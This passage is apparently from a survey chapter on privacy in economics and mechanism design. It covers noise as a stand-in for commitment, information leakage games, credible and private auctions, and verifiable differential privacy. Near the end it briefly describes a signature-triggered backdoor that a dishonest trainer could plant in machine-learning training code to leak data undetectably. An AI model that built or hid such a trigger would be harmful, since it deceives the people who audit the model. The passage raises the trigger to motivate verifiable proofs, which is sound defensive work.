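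The reversal also happens only if the issuer can't make binding promises. With w = 1 again, if the issuer sees purchases exactly but can commit to showing the low-rate card to only 58% of buyers, it is right 59.6% of the time. This is the same as with the best level of noise, so noise acts as a substitute for the commitment. Without either, the issuer would want to show the low-rate card to every buyer, because buyers are more likely than not to be creditworthy, and consumers would foresee this.

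In other models, too, the party using the data benefits from restraint. In *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024), buyers with high valuations can pay to disguise themselves. If the disguise costs $1 and lowers the price by $4, the seller does best to use its information exactly a quarter of the time. Using it more often makes the disguise worthwhile, and the seller's payoff drops. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies decisions based on figures that people can inflate, such as credit scores. Suppose a lender has adjusted its formula until new data no longer change it, and now raises its estimate of a borrower by 0.7 points for each point of score. Its estimates would be more accurate if it committed to a weight of about 0.6, because borrowers would then inflate their scores less. If skill at inflating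 scores is unrelated to creditworthiness, the average squared error falls by about 9%. The lender would be tempted to break this commitment, because the most accurate weight for the less inflated scores is about 0.75.

*Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) shows that the form of the decision also matters. Applicants put effort into preparing for a noisy test that an evaluator uses to approve or reject them. When the test is already precise, making it more precise leads more unqualified applicants to prepare, which leaves the evaluator worse off. This happens because extra effort helps most near the pass mark, which draws in people who would otherwise not prepare. In a contrasting example where the reward rises steadily with reputation, more precision always helps the evaluator. It also always helps if the evaluator can commit to a pass mark in advance.

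Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2020) reach a similar result in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*. In a relationship that unfolds over time, such as that between an investor and a start-up, too much transparency can slow down learning.

These models all assume that people work out how others will use their data. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) tested this in an experiment where participants' behaviour affected the prices they faced. In a survey about films, participants failed to respond successfully to the personalized pricing, even though the experimenters gave them the best conditions for doing so. For consumers like these, the calculation that holds behaviour fixed is the better guide, and more noise means less information.

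### Buyers who can hide their purchases

In the camera market, somebody else sets the noise, whereas in Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman's *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, published in 2012 as *Hide and Seek*, each buyer decides whether to be seen. A seller offers the same good in two periods and can charge recognized customers a different price in the second. After buying, a customer can delete the record at a cost c. In this model, free anonymity (c = 0) harms customers and helps the seller. The table is for buyers' values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with both periods counting equally.

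| Cost of hiding | First-period buyers who hide | First price | Consumers' total payoff | Seller's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.22 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.321 | 0.444 |
| 0.29 | None | 0.29 | 0.347 | 0.449 |
| 0.30 or more | None | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.450 |

If hiding is too expensive for anyone to do, the seller charges recognized customers 0.6 in the second period and everyone else 0.3. Because customers can wait for the lower price, the first-period price must also be 0.3. If hiding is free, the seller charges 0.5 in both periods. Consumers do best between these extremes, when hiding is just expensive enough that nobody does it.

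Unlike the card issuer, this seller never learns more when privacy improves. When customers can hide for free, it learns nothing about them and earns its highest profit. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the seller would like to promise not to use its records but can't, and that the customers' hiding has the same effect as that promise.

### Players who add their own noise

*Price of Privacy in the Keynesian Beauty Contest* (Elzayn and Schutzman, 2019) studies players who add noise to their own actions. The game is named after a newspaper contest that John Maynard Keynes described, in which readers win by picking the faces most other readers pick. In the modern version, players guess an unknown number, such as the value of an asset, and lose payoff according to the squared distance of their guess from the truth and from the average guess. Each player sees a public estimate of the number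 and a private one.

In equilibrium, each player reports a weighted average of their private estimate and the public one. If both estimates are equally reliable and the two kinds of distance count equally, players in a large group put a weight of one third on their private estimate. Anyone who knows the public estimate and the weight can then recover a player's private estimate exactly from their report.

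Elzayn and Schutzman add a loss of 1/ν to the payoff, where ν is the variance of the noise a player adds to the guess. If privacy has weight β and the original game has weight 1 − β, the best variance is √(β / (1 − β)). With equal weights, ν is 1, and if each estimate also has a variance of 1, the players' losses in the original game rise from 1/3 to 4/3. But averaging 100 of the guesses largely cancels the noise, so the variance of the average grows by only about 2%.

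In this game, guesses always become less accurate as players value privacy more. One reason is that the weight on the private estimate stays at one third however much players value privacy, because exposure is measured by 1/ν, which does not depend on that weight. An observer's uncertainty about the private estimate depends on both ν and the weight, so players who cared about that uncertainty would have a reason to rely more on the public estimate as well as to add noise.

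The noise does not provide differential privacy, because private estimates can be any distance apart and noise of a fixed variance can't hide very large differences.

### Noise in a game that unfolds over time

Chiu and Hale (2026), in *The Cost of Differential Privacy in Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study agents who steer a shared system over many steps. Each has a state, such as a position, and a private target for it. The agents send noisy versions of their states and targets to a cloud computer, which calculates equilibrium controls for all of them. An agent's cost is a weighted sum of squared distances from the targets, plus a penalty for control effort.

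If only the targets are noisy and no weight is negative, noise never lowers anyone's cost. In a simulation with two agents, one added noise to its target with ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, and its average cost rose from 6.03 to 8.04. When Chiu and Hale instead gave each agent a negative weight on the distance from its own target, rewarding it for being far away, the noise lowered the first agent's cost from −4.47 to −6.45.

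Nearly all of this gain arises because the model's score measures distance from the noisy target instead of the true one. The noise has a variance of 1 in each of two coordinates, and each coordinate has a weight of −1, so the score drops by 2 even if no agent moves differently. The controls in the simulation are also very weak, with one unit moving a state by only 0.01, and the theorem behind the example holds only when controls are weak enough. An agent in this example that wanted to be far from its true target would gain almost nothing by adding noise. The card issuer's gain, by contrast, comes entirely from consumers buying differently when the noise changes.

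## Hiding which rule produced the answer

A player who adds random noise relies on nobody else seeing the draw. Information leakage games measure how much that secrecy is worth. *Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) introduced them for computer security, where a program's output or running time can reveal a password. A defender picks one of several rules for turning a secret into an output, and an attacker picks how to probe the rule, for example by choosing an input. The attacker's payoff is the amount of information that leaks, and the defender's is the negative of that amount.

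### A coin worth hiding

Suppose Bea lets a program tell Abe whether she is looking for another job. One program gives her true answer and another gives the opposite. Abe initially thinks there is a one-half chance that she is looking. If he knows which program is running, he learns for certain whether she is, with either program.

Now suppose Bea picks the program by tossing a fair coin. If Abe sees how the coin lands, he still learns her type. If he doesn't, a "yes" is equally likely from an employee who is looking and from one who isn't, so his estimate stays at one half.

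Hiding the choice doesn't change the expected value of a monetary prize. A longer paper with the same title, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020), describes a prize in one of two chests, which hold 100 and 200 gold coins. If a fair coin toss decides the chest, the winner's expected prize is 150 coins, whether or not they ever learn which chest it was. Standard game theory values every mixed strategy this way, as the average of its pure strategies. By that method, a random choice between Bea's two programs would count as complete exposure.

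Randomized response is a hidden mixture of these two programs. If Bea uses the truthful one with probability p, Abe can guess her type correctly with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. His chance is 1 when p is 0 or 1, 3/4 when p = 3/4, and 1/2 when p = 1/2. If he could see the coin that picks the program, his chance would be 1 for every p.

### Why the leak is convex

An attacker who sees which rule ran can choose the best guess for each pair of rule and output. An attacker who doesn't see it must make the same guess after a given output, whichever rule produced it. The second attacker has fewer options and so can't do better on average.

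To put this in symbols, suppose the secret is x with probability π(x), the defender uses rule i with probability μᵢ, and rule i then produces output y with probability Pᵢ(y | x). The attacker's chance of guessing correctly is

hidden choice: Σ_y max_x Σᵢ μᵢ π(x) Pᵢ(y | x)

visible choice: Σ_y Σᵢ μᵢ max_x π(x) Pᵢ(y | x).

The two lines differ only in whether the maximum is taken before or after the sum over rules. The maximum of a sum is never more than the sum of the maxima, so the hidden leak is never larger than the visible one. The visible leak is the average of the separate rules' leaks, so the hidden leak is convex in the defender's mixture, meaning that its value at a mixture is never above the average of its values at the ingredients.

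Hiding which rule was used doesn't help the defender if, for each output, the same guess is best under every rule. It helps most when the best guesses under different rules are opposite, as with Bea's two programs.

### Vulnerability

One way to measure a leak is by the chance of a correct guess. Alvim and colleagues use the more general term vulnerability, which they define as any continuous, convex function of the attacker's beliefs. Leakage is the increase from the vulnerability before an output to the vulnerability after it, averaged over the possible outputs. It can be expressed as a difference or a ratio. When Abe's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1/2 to 1, the difference is 1/2 and the ratio is 2.

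Suppose Abe is equally likely to end up 90% sure or 30% sure that Bea is looking. If he couldn't tell these two cases apart, he would be 60% sure.

| Abe's estimate | Chance of a correct guess | Shannon entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.97 |

Merging the two cases lowers his chance of guessing correctly from 0.80 to 0.60. It also raises his entropy. The negative of entropy is convex, so it counts as a measure of vulnerability. A measure is convex exactly when seeing an output never lowers it on average and further processing of the output never raises it.

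### Where expected payoffs break down

The usual justification for averaging payoffs relies on an axiom called independence. A player who prefers one option to another should still prefer it when a coin toss might replace either option with the same third one.

An attacker's preferences violate this. Suppose Abe can question a program that tells the truth 80% of the time or one that tells the truth 90% of the time. He prefers the second. Then suppose a hidden fair coin flip may replace whichever program he chooses with one that tells the truth only 10% of the time. If he chooses the first, he gets the truth 45% of the time, so he can bet on the opposite and be right 55% of the time. If he chooses the second, he gets the truth exactly half the time and learns nothing from it, so he now prefers the first.

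These games still have Nash equilibria. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss and the attacker's payoff is continuous, convex in the defender's mixture and concave in the attacker's. The payoff doesn't have to be an average over both mixtures. The attacker knows their own probe, so the payoff is an average over the attacker's mixture and therefore concave in it. In equilibrium the attacker knows the probabilities in the defender's mixture but not which rule the defender drew.

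Alvim and colleagues showed in 2017 that the attacker may need to randomize too. In their example, Don has either 0 or 1 million, and a server compares his wealth with a figure that Alex enters. Alex intercepts the reply. Don can have the server report whether his wealth is at most Alex's figure or whether it is at least that much. If Alex enters 0, the first report reveals his wealth and the second is always "yes". If she enters 1 million, the second reveals his wealth and the first is always "yes". If Don could predict her figure, he would pick the uninformative report and she would learn nothing. In equilibrium both choose at random with equal chances, and Alex guesses his wealth correctly 75% of the time. Don gains only because Alex can't predict his choice. Hiding it after the reply arrives wouldn't help him, because for each reply, the same guess is best under both reports.

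### Who moves first and who sees the rule

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) compares versions of the game that differ in the order of moves and in whether the attacker finds out which rule ran. In its running example, adapted here to Bea and Abe, Bea has two programs that can answer for her, and Abe can ask by text or by phone. His prior on her type is one half. The table gives each program's behaviour and Abe's chance of guessing her type if he knows which program answered.

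| | Abe asks by text | Abe asks by phone |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Always "no" (50%) | The truth (100%) |
| Program 2 | The opposite of the truth (100%) | The truth one time in three (67%) |

With best play on both sides, his chance becomes:

| Order of moves | Abe sees which program ran | The program stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bea first | 100% | 71% |
| Both at once | 80% | 71% |
| Abe first | 67% | 50% |

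If Bea moves first and Abe sees her choice, he picks the method that exposes her. If he doesn't see it, moving first makes no difference, so the top two hidden games are the same. In both, she uses program 1 with probability 4/7, and either of Abe's methods gives him a 5/7 chance of success.

When Abe moves first and the program stays hidden, Bea can prevent him from learning anything. If he texts, she uses program 1. If he phones, she uses program 1 a quarter of the time and program 2 otherwise, so he hears the truth exactly half the time. She has to randomize even though she moves last and knows what he did, which a player in that position never needs to do in ordinary games.

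Alvim and colleagues prove that, for any prior and any vulnerability, the leak never grows when moving down the table or from the visible column to the hidden one. The only two games whose order can vary are the visible game in which the attacker moves first and the hidden game with simultaneous moves. In this example their values are 67% and 71%, but they would be 100% and 67% if program 2 always gave the opposite of the truth.

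The benefit of hiding can be small. In an example from the 2017 and 2020 papers, 30 phone users pass messages among themselves to disguise the sender. An attacker adds a spying phone at one of nine places, and the defender adds a trustworthy one. If the defender always uses the best single place, the attacker can identify the sender up to 9.3% of the time. This falls to 8.8% if the defender chooses the place at random, with the best probabilities, and hides the choice from the attacker.

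These games also leave out much of Bea's situation. Only leakage counts, so a program that said "no" to every question would be ideal. The theory is therefore useful only when every available rule does the job the defender needs. The defender also picks a rule without regard to the secret, unlike in the earlier signalling games, where only the employees who were looking had a reason to lie. Alvim and colleagues expect that letting the choice depend on the secret would sometimes help the defender a good deal.

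### When the payoff is ε

The 2020 paper adds games in which the payoff is the smallest ε for which the resulting rule is differentially private. A hidden mixture is then never worse than the worst rule in it. Let ε be the value for the worst rule. For every rule i, every output y and every pair of neighbouring secrets x and x′,

Pᵢ(y | x) ≤ e^ε × Pᵢ(y | x′).

Multiplying each inequality by the rule's probability μᵢ and adding them up gives the same inequality for the mixture.

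If the attacker sees which rule ran, the mixture's ε equals the largest ε among its rules, however rarely the defender uses that rule. The output then includes the rule's name, so the probability μᵢ of choosing rule i appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels. The rules' ε values are not averaged because ε describes the worst case.

A hidden mixture can still leak more than the average of the programs it mixes. Suppose one program says "yes" for 90% of employees who are looking and 10% of the others, so ε = ln 9, or 2.20. Another says "yes" for 1% of those who are looking and 3% of the others, so ε = ln 3, or 1.10. A hidden fair coin between them says "yes" for 45.5% and 6.5%, a ratio of 7, so ε is 1.95, while the average of the two values is 1.65. The leak is therefore not convex, and the theorem guarantees only that it stays at or below the maximum. Some mixtures leak much less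 than either program. If Bea uses the first one about 2.4% of the time, both types get a "yes" equally often and ε is 0.

These games also have equilibria, which show how the defender should mix rules but give little indication of what an attacker will do. Any attacker strategy that uses every probe with nonzero probability is optimal, because only the worst probe matters. If the choice of rule is visible, the defender has no reason to mix and picks the rule whose worst case is mildest.

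Alvim and colleagues apply this to criminal records from Broward County, Florida. A person wants to hide the status of their case, such as pretrial or probation, while giving researchers their ethnicity, gender, language and marital status, which all correlate with it. An analyst may see only one of the four attributes, and the person can add heavy noise to only one attribute and light noise to the rest. The best hidden mixture puts the heavy noise on ethnicity 57% of the time, on marital status 41% and on gender 2%. Its ε is 0.39, compared with 0.60 for the best visible choice.

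### Asking until the coin shows

All these results assume that the attacker sees one output. Alvim and colleagues leave repeated observations to future work, but simple cases show what can go wrong. The result depends largely on how often Bea tosses the coin.

Suppose she tosses the coin once and keeps the same program. If the coin chose between the truthful and the reversing program, Abe can ask something he already knows, such as whether she works for him. If the answer is "no", he learns that the program reverses answers and can decode the rest. Even without such a question, if Bea and Carl share one coin, Abe can compare their answers and learn whether they are of the same type.

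If Bea tosses a fair coin before every answer, Abe never learns anything, but the answers are useless to everybody. With any other mixture, the ε values add up and the protection weakens with each answer. In the game with text and phone, Bea uses program 1 with probability 4/7, which makes Abe's two methods equally good for a single question. Both programs text "no" if she is looking, and program 2 texts "yes" if she isn't, so a single "yes" by text proves that she isn't. After five questions, Abe guesses correctly 97% of the time by text and 86% by phone, so the best mixture against one question is not the best against five.

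The theorems apply again if Bea treats a whole series of questions as one probe and all the answers as one output. Hiding the coin then never hurts her, but she has to choose her mixture for the whole series, including questions that Abe bases on earlier answers.

The attacker may also identify the rule without asking again. Alvim and colleagues note that programs may differ in running time, and that an output only one program can produce reveals which one ran.

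Their main application shows how much a limit on attempts matters. A password checker that compares bits in order and stops at the first mismatch reveals, through its running time, how many leading bits were right. Always comparing every bit prevents this, but takes n comparisons for an n-bit password instead of about two on average. The compromise is to compare the bits in a random order. In a three-bit example, an attacker starts with a 44% chance of guessing the password. One well-chosen attempt raises that chance to 93% against any fixed order, but only to 66% against a hidden random one.

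An attacker with unlimited attempts can find the password even when its bits are checked in random order. The time to the first mismatch tends to be shorter when more bits are wrong, so the attacker can work out how many are wrong by submitting the same guess many times. Changing one bit and repeating the test shows whether that bit was right. A 20-bit password has about a million possible values, but 21 different guesses, each repeated a few hundred times, would usually be enough to find it. Locking the account after a few failed attempts prevents this.

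## When the operator can cheat or look

A limit on password attempts works only if whoever runs the system enforces it. Most of the mechanisms described so far also assume that the operator, whether an auctioneer, a mediator or a data curator, follows the rules. But operators see more than anyone else and can often gain by cheating.

### What a second-price auction reveals

Suppose Abe auctions a painting to Bea, Carl and Dana, who value it at 4, 3 and 1. All values are whole numbers from 0 to 4, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. Bea wins and pays 3.

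Bea learns from the price that her strongest rival bid 3. Carl and Dana learn only that somebody beat them. Abe learns all three values, which is more than he needs. He knows that Bea would have paid 4, which helps him if he ever sells to her again, and that Dana's value is 1 rather than 2, which made no difference to the result.

Abe can also cheat by telling Bea that the second-highest bid was 4. She can't object, because Carl might have bid 4 and lost the tie, and the losers see nothing unusual. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted cheating a trusting mail bidder this way, charging him his full bid on every lot even when the next-highest bid was much lower.

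### Credible auctions

Akbarpour and Li ask which auctions an auctioneer would run honestly without being forced to. In their model, the auctioneer communicates with each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is safe if what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of values for the other bidders would have produced the same messages and result under the rules. An auction is credible if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff than following the rules.

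The sealed second-price auction is not credible, but the sealed first-price auction is, because the winner pays her own bid and would notice any other price. In a first-price auction, however, bidders have to bid below their true values to gain anything, and how far below depends on what they expect their rivals to bid.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Abe can invent rival bids to push it higher, but he doesn't know Bea's limit, so he may lose the sale. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and he starts at 50, the reserve price that maximizes his revenue. If the last rival quits at 60, Bea's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 100. Pushing on to 70 would succeed three times in four and bring in 52.5 on average, less than the 60 he can have now. With a lower starting price, cheating can be profitable. If he had started at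 0 and the last rival had quit at 20, pushing on to 50 would bring in 31.25 on average, more than the 20 he could have had.

Akbarpour and Li prove that a revenue-maximizing auction in which only the winner pays can have any two of these properties, but not all three: it collects sealed bids in one round, makes honesty a dominant strategy, and is credible. Their result assumes that bidders know what the seller wants. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller's cost is private, even the optimal first-price auction is not credible. For example, if the rules tell a high-cost seller to refuse a bid that would still earn him a profit, he can accept it and pretend that his cost is lower. An ascending auction can be credible even when the seller's cost is private.

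### Hiding bids from the auctioneer

Abe could charge Bea exactly her limit only because he knew it. Several standards describe what an auction should hide, but they differ on whom to hide it from.

Gao and Tang (2026), in *Private From Whom?*, describe a strict standard that Brandt and Sandholm call unconditional privacy. The bidders run the auction by exchanging messages among themselves, and nobody may learn anything about the others beyond what the outcome reveals. This must hold against coalitions of any size with unlimited computing power, which is a stronger guarantee than the honest-majority protocols described earlier provide. In many settings, no protocol meets this standard.

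*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) defines contextual privacy, which restricts only what the auctioneer learns. If two possible values for one bidder lead to the same winner and payments when everyone else's values are fixed, the auctioneer must end up with the same record of questions and answers for both. For example, Abe must not find out whether Dana's value is 1 or 2 if both lead to the same outcome.

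No second-price auction with three or more bidders can meet this standard, even if it protects only the losers. Suppose Bea's value is 4, while Carl and Dana each have either 1 or 3. The price is 3 if either of them has a 3, and 1 otherwise. Abe has to ask one of them first, say Carl. If Dana then turns out to have a 3, the price is 3 whatever Carl answered, so Abe didn't need to learn Carl's value. If he asks Dana first, the same problem arises when Carl has a 3.

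A descending first-price auction does meet it. Abe lowers the price until somebody claims the painting, and learns nothing about the losers except that they didn't claim it sooner. But the losers learn what the winner paid, which a sealed-bid auction would have hidden from them.

### Private from whom?

In a paper that first appeared in November 2025, Gao and Tang prove that this conflict is general. Suppose Bea and Carl each value an item at 0 or 1, the corresponding bids are 0 and ½, and Bea wins ties. If Bea has a 0, Abe must ask Carl for his value to find out who wins. If Bea has a 1, she wins whatever Carl's value is. If Abe then skips the question, Carl will notice and infer that Bea has a 1. If Abe asks anyway, he learns Carl's value without needing it. Every protocol with private messages and no randomness has to reveal one or the other.

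Gao and Tang therefore compare protocols for the same auction rule. A protocol is on their Privacy Frontier if every alternative that reveals less to one person reveals more to another. The sealed second-price auction is not on the frontier, because in an ascending auction the bidders learn exactly as much but Abe doesn't learn how much the winner would have paid.

Haupt and Hitzig's version of the ascending auction reveals still less to Abe. He raises the price for Bea and Carl alone until Carl drops out at 3, and then asks Dana whether her value is at least 3. She says no, and he learns nothing more about her value. But Dana learns from the question that the lower of the other two values is 3. An auctioneer who buys from the same firms every month might prefer this version to reassure them, while firms that compete with one another might prefer the ordinary ascending auction.

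### Protecting losers invites cheating

Full contextual privacy is impossible in a second-price auction, so *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) considers a weaker version that is possible. Under lower-tail contextual privacy, the auctioneer may learn which loser set the price, but not how far below the price the other losers' values were. When the values are 4, 3 and 1, Abe must not be able to tell Dana's 1 from a 2, but he may be able to tell either from a 3.

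A descending second-price auction achieves this. Abe asks each bidder whether their value is at least 4, then at least 3, and so on, and stops at the second yes. Bea says yes at 4 and Carl at 3, so Abe knows only that Dana's value is below 4. But he learns that Bea's value is 4 before he learns the price, so he can charge her 4 instead of 3.

Nakamura and Okamoto's October 2026 paper proves that no deterministic second-price auction run by private questions can have both lower-tail privacy and credibility when there are at least three bidders and three possible values. The paper uses a weak form of credibility, which rules out only undetectable deviations that sometimes raise revenue and never lower it.

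The proof uses the first question whose answer could depend on the bidder's value. Suppose Abe asks Carl this question when the other two bidders might both have a 4. If they do, Carl loses with any lower value and the price is 4, so privacy requires him to give the same answer for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The question can therefore only separate 4 from lower values. If Carl's answer shows that he has a 4, Abe can work out all of Carl's later answers without asking. Abe questions the others, and if Carl has won, Abe sends him the questions that go with the highest price Carl could have faced and charges that price.

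The gain from cheating can be large. With three bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the honest price in the descending auction averages 50, but Abe can charge close to the winner's full value, which averages 75.

| Auction | What Abe learns about Bea (4) | About Carl (3) | About Dana (1) | Can he overcharge Bea undetected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed second-price | 4 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
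| Descending second-price | 4 | 3 | Below 4 | Yes |
| Ascending | At least 3 | 3 | 1 | Only by risking the sale |
| Sealed first-price | 4 | 3 | 1 | No |

A credible second-price auction can protect at most two of the bidders for every set of values. Lower-tail privacy and credibility become compatible if Abe must announce the price to everyone and name the bidder who set it, but everybody then learns Carl's value. Nakamura and Okamoto leave open whether private randomness would help.

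### Bids that leak to other bidders

Bids can also reach rivals during the auction. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (Häfner, Pycia and Zeng, 2026) models auctions in which some bidders see others' bids before choosing their own. The designer can't prevent the leak and may not know who sees what. Such leaks happen, for instance, when traders with fast connections see orders on their way to a market.

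Suppose Bea and Carl have values between 0 and 100 and take part in a first-price auction, where the usual equilibrium is to bid half one's value. Bea's value is 80, so she bids 40. If Carl sees this, he can win with a bid of 41 even if his value is only 50. In a second-price auction, seeing her bid of 80 wouldn't help him, because he would have to pay 80 to win.

Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium leakage-proof if no player uses leaked information. They prove that a mechanism can give players the same expected payoffs under every pattern of leaks only if it has such an equilibrium. The sealed first-price auction, which is credible, may therefore fail when bids leak. The sealed second-price auction is leakage-proof but not credible. The ascending auction is leakage-proof and can also be credible.

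An auctioneer may leak bids on purpose. *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets* (2026) studies markets where some bidders react faster than others. The seller gains nothing by leaking bids if all bidders are equally fast or if only one can respond after seeing the others' bids. If at least two can, the seller generally gains, because the fast bidders then have to outbid each other rather than just beat the leaked bid. *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions* (2026) points out that corrupt auctioneers do harm beyond the money they take, because honest bidders who expect corruption bid differently or stay away.

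### Sealing bids with commitments

The results on privacy and credibility assume that Abe and the bidders can only ask and answer questions. Cryptography gives them other tools, such as commitment schemes, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment is hiding, so nobody can read the message until its author opens it, and binding, so the author can't change the message after committing to it.

Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, use commitments in a sealed second-price auction with a reserve price. The design builds on work by Ferreira and Weinberg. Each bidder posts a commitment to a bid on a public ledger, along with a deposit. Once all the commitments are visible, bidders must open them, and anyone who refuses loses the deposit.

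Abe can still enter fake bids, but he has to choose them before seeing the real ones. A single fake bid that he must open does no more for him than a reserve price. He would do better with several if he could choose which to open. Suppose Bea bids 90, Carl bids 60, and Abe has planted bids of 70, 80 and 100. He would like to open the 70 and the 80, which raises the price from 60 to 80, and leave the 100 sealed so that Bea still wins. He then forfeits the deposit on the 100, so a large enough deposit makes the scheme unprofitable. The ledger also stops him from getting Bea to open her bid before he has collected the others.

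Ganesh and Zhang extend the design to sales of several items, including sales with separate limits for different regions. The auctioneer can now also lie about the supply, for example by announcing three items when he has two and letting a fake bidder win the third. They prove that deposits still keep him honest, provided extremely high values are rare enough. An ascending version with commitments works without this condition.

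Online auctions often have a platform between the seller and the buyers. The platform can cheat both sides, for example by telling Bea that the price is 4, telling the seller that it is 2, and keeping the difference. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (Chung, Wu and Shi, 2025) mentions an antitrust suit that the US Department of Justice brought against Google in 2023 over its advertising auctions.

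Chung and colleagues stress that running the auction by secure computation would not solve the problem. Anyone can join an online auction under a false name, and the platform can make deals with buyers. Suppose its fee is 10% of the price. If Carl raises his losing bid from 3 to 4, Bea pays 4 and the fee rises from 0.3 to 0.4, at no cost to Carl. Chung and colleagues prove that the platform's fee must not depend on the revenue if buyers are to bid honestly and the platform is to gain nothing by teaming up with one of them. No auction can keep buyers honest and also withstand a platform that teams up with two of them. In a second-price auction, for instance, Carl could withdraw his bid so that Bea pays 1 instead of 3.

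They also design an auction that achieves most of what remains possible in a fixed number of rounds. It takes less work than general secure computation because they require only that cheating be no more profitable than it would be with the ideal trusted party. The total work grows nearly in proportion to the number of buyers, whereas with general methods it grows at least with the square of that number.

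### Proving that hidden rules are fair

Operators may have secrets too. If buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a seller who maximizes expected profit posts a price halfway between the seller's cost and 100, so a buyer who sees a price of 70 can infer that the cost is 40.

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, recount how the poet Goethe tried to find out what a publisher would pay for a poem by leaving a sealed minimum price with his lawyer. The publisher would name an offer and, if it met the minimum, pay only the minimum. His best offer should therefore have been the most he was willing to pay, but the lawyer leaked the minimum, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

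Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The seller first publishes a commitment to the mechanism, with a proof that the mechanism gives the buyer no reason to lie or stay away. The buyer then reports a value. Finally, the seller announces the outcome, with a proof that the committed mechanism produces that outcome for the reported value. The method works for any mechanism and any number of players.

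Committing to a price can be simple. All parties agree on a large prime number and two random numbers, g and h. In a toy example, the prime is 23, g is 2, h is 3, and each power is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Abe wants to commit to a price of 5, which is 101 in binary. For each digit, he publishes a random power of h if the digit is 1, or of g if it is 0. If he picks 3², 2⁴ and 3⁵, he publishes 9, 16 and 13. Bea can't tell which digits they stand for, because 2⁵, 3⁶ and 2⁷ also leave remainders of 9, 16 and 13.

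With numbers this small, Abe could cheat by claiming that the 9 came from 2⁵, which would change the first digit to 0 and the price to 1. With a large enough prime, finding both exponents would be computationally infeasible. If Bea reports a value of 6, Abe can reveal the exponents and she pays 5. If she reports 3, he proves that the price is above 3 without revealing by how much. Canetti and colleagues note that a smartwatch could do the calculations.

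These proofs protect the seller's secrets, but Bea still reveals her value to him. They also don't show that every report came from a real bidder, only that the outcome follows from the reports.

### Blaming the noise

Random noise gives an operator another way to cheat. Suppose a curator publishes the number of employees who are looking for another job, with Laplace noise at ε = ln 3. The true total is 30, but the curator wants a higher figure and publishes 32. Properly drawn noise would move the total by more than 2 one time in nine, so nobody can prove that the curator cheated. In Akbarpour and Li's terms, every false figure has an innocent explanation, because Laplace noise can produce any number.

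Verifiable differential privacy requires the curator to prove that the output came from the real data and the promised noise. Kwon and Fan's *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) provides such a proof for the exponential mechanism, the rule the film seller used to pick a price. Suppose an analyst publishes a private estimate of the median salary of five employees earning $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000.

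1. Each employee picks a random number and posts a commitment to it and to their salary on a public board. They then send both numbers privately to the analyst.
2. The analyst gives each possible answer a weight that shrinks with its distance in rank from the middle. At ε = ln 9, the weights of the five salaries are 1, 3, 9, 3 and 1, which add up to 17.
3. The analyst adds up the employees' random numbers, divides by 17 and uses the remainder to pick the answer. Remainder 0 means $30,000, 1 to 3 mean $40,000, 4 to 12 mean $50,000, 13 to 15 mean $60,000, and 16 means $70,000. If the random numbers add up to 1,000, the remainder is 14 and the answer is $60,000.
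4. The analyst publishes the answer with a short zero-knowledge proof that these calculations are correct and that the data match the commitments on the board.
5. Anyone can check the proof against the board without seeing the salaries.

The analyst can't steer the result, because the employees fixed the random numbers in advance. The remainder is close to uniformly random as long as at least one employee chose at random. For up to 7,000 entries, the analyst's computer produces the proof in minutes, and checking it takes less than a second. In practice the weights are rounded to whole numbers, and the privacy guarantee holds only against attackers with limited computing power.

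The proof covers only what the analyst publishes. The analyst still sees every salary and could sell the list. The analyst also knows the answer before anyone else and could decline to publish it. Kwon and Fan assume that the employees follow the protocol and don't collude with the analyst, so their proof doesn't cover employees who report false salaries.

A sceptical employee might instead test the analyst's software by running it on many made-up datasets and checking whether the outputs vary as they should. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026) show why such tests can't establish differential privacy for programs that train machine-learning models on private data. A dishonest trainer can build in a secret trigger that makes the program reveal the data if the dataset contains a message with a valid digital signature. Otherwise,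 the program behaves properly. Nobody without the signing key can produce such a message, so no feasible amount of testing will find the trigger.

Bell and colleagues instead have the trainer prove that it carried out the steps that guarantee privacy. For one class of training problems, their method produces a proof that takes less computing to check than the training itself. On a standard set of handwritten digits, verification took three hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for an earlier approach.

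## What a protocol for answering questions can honestly claim

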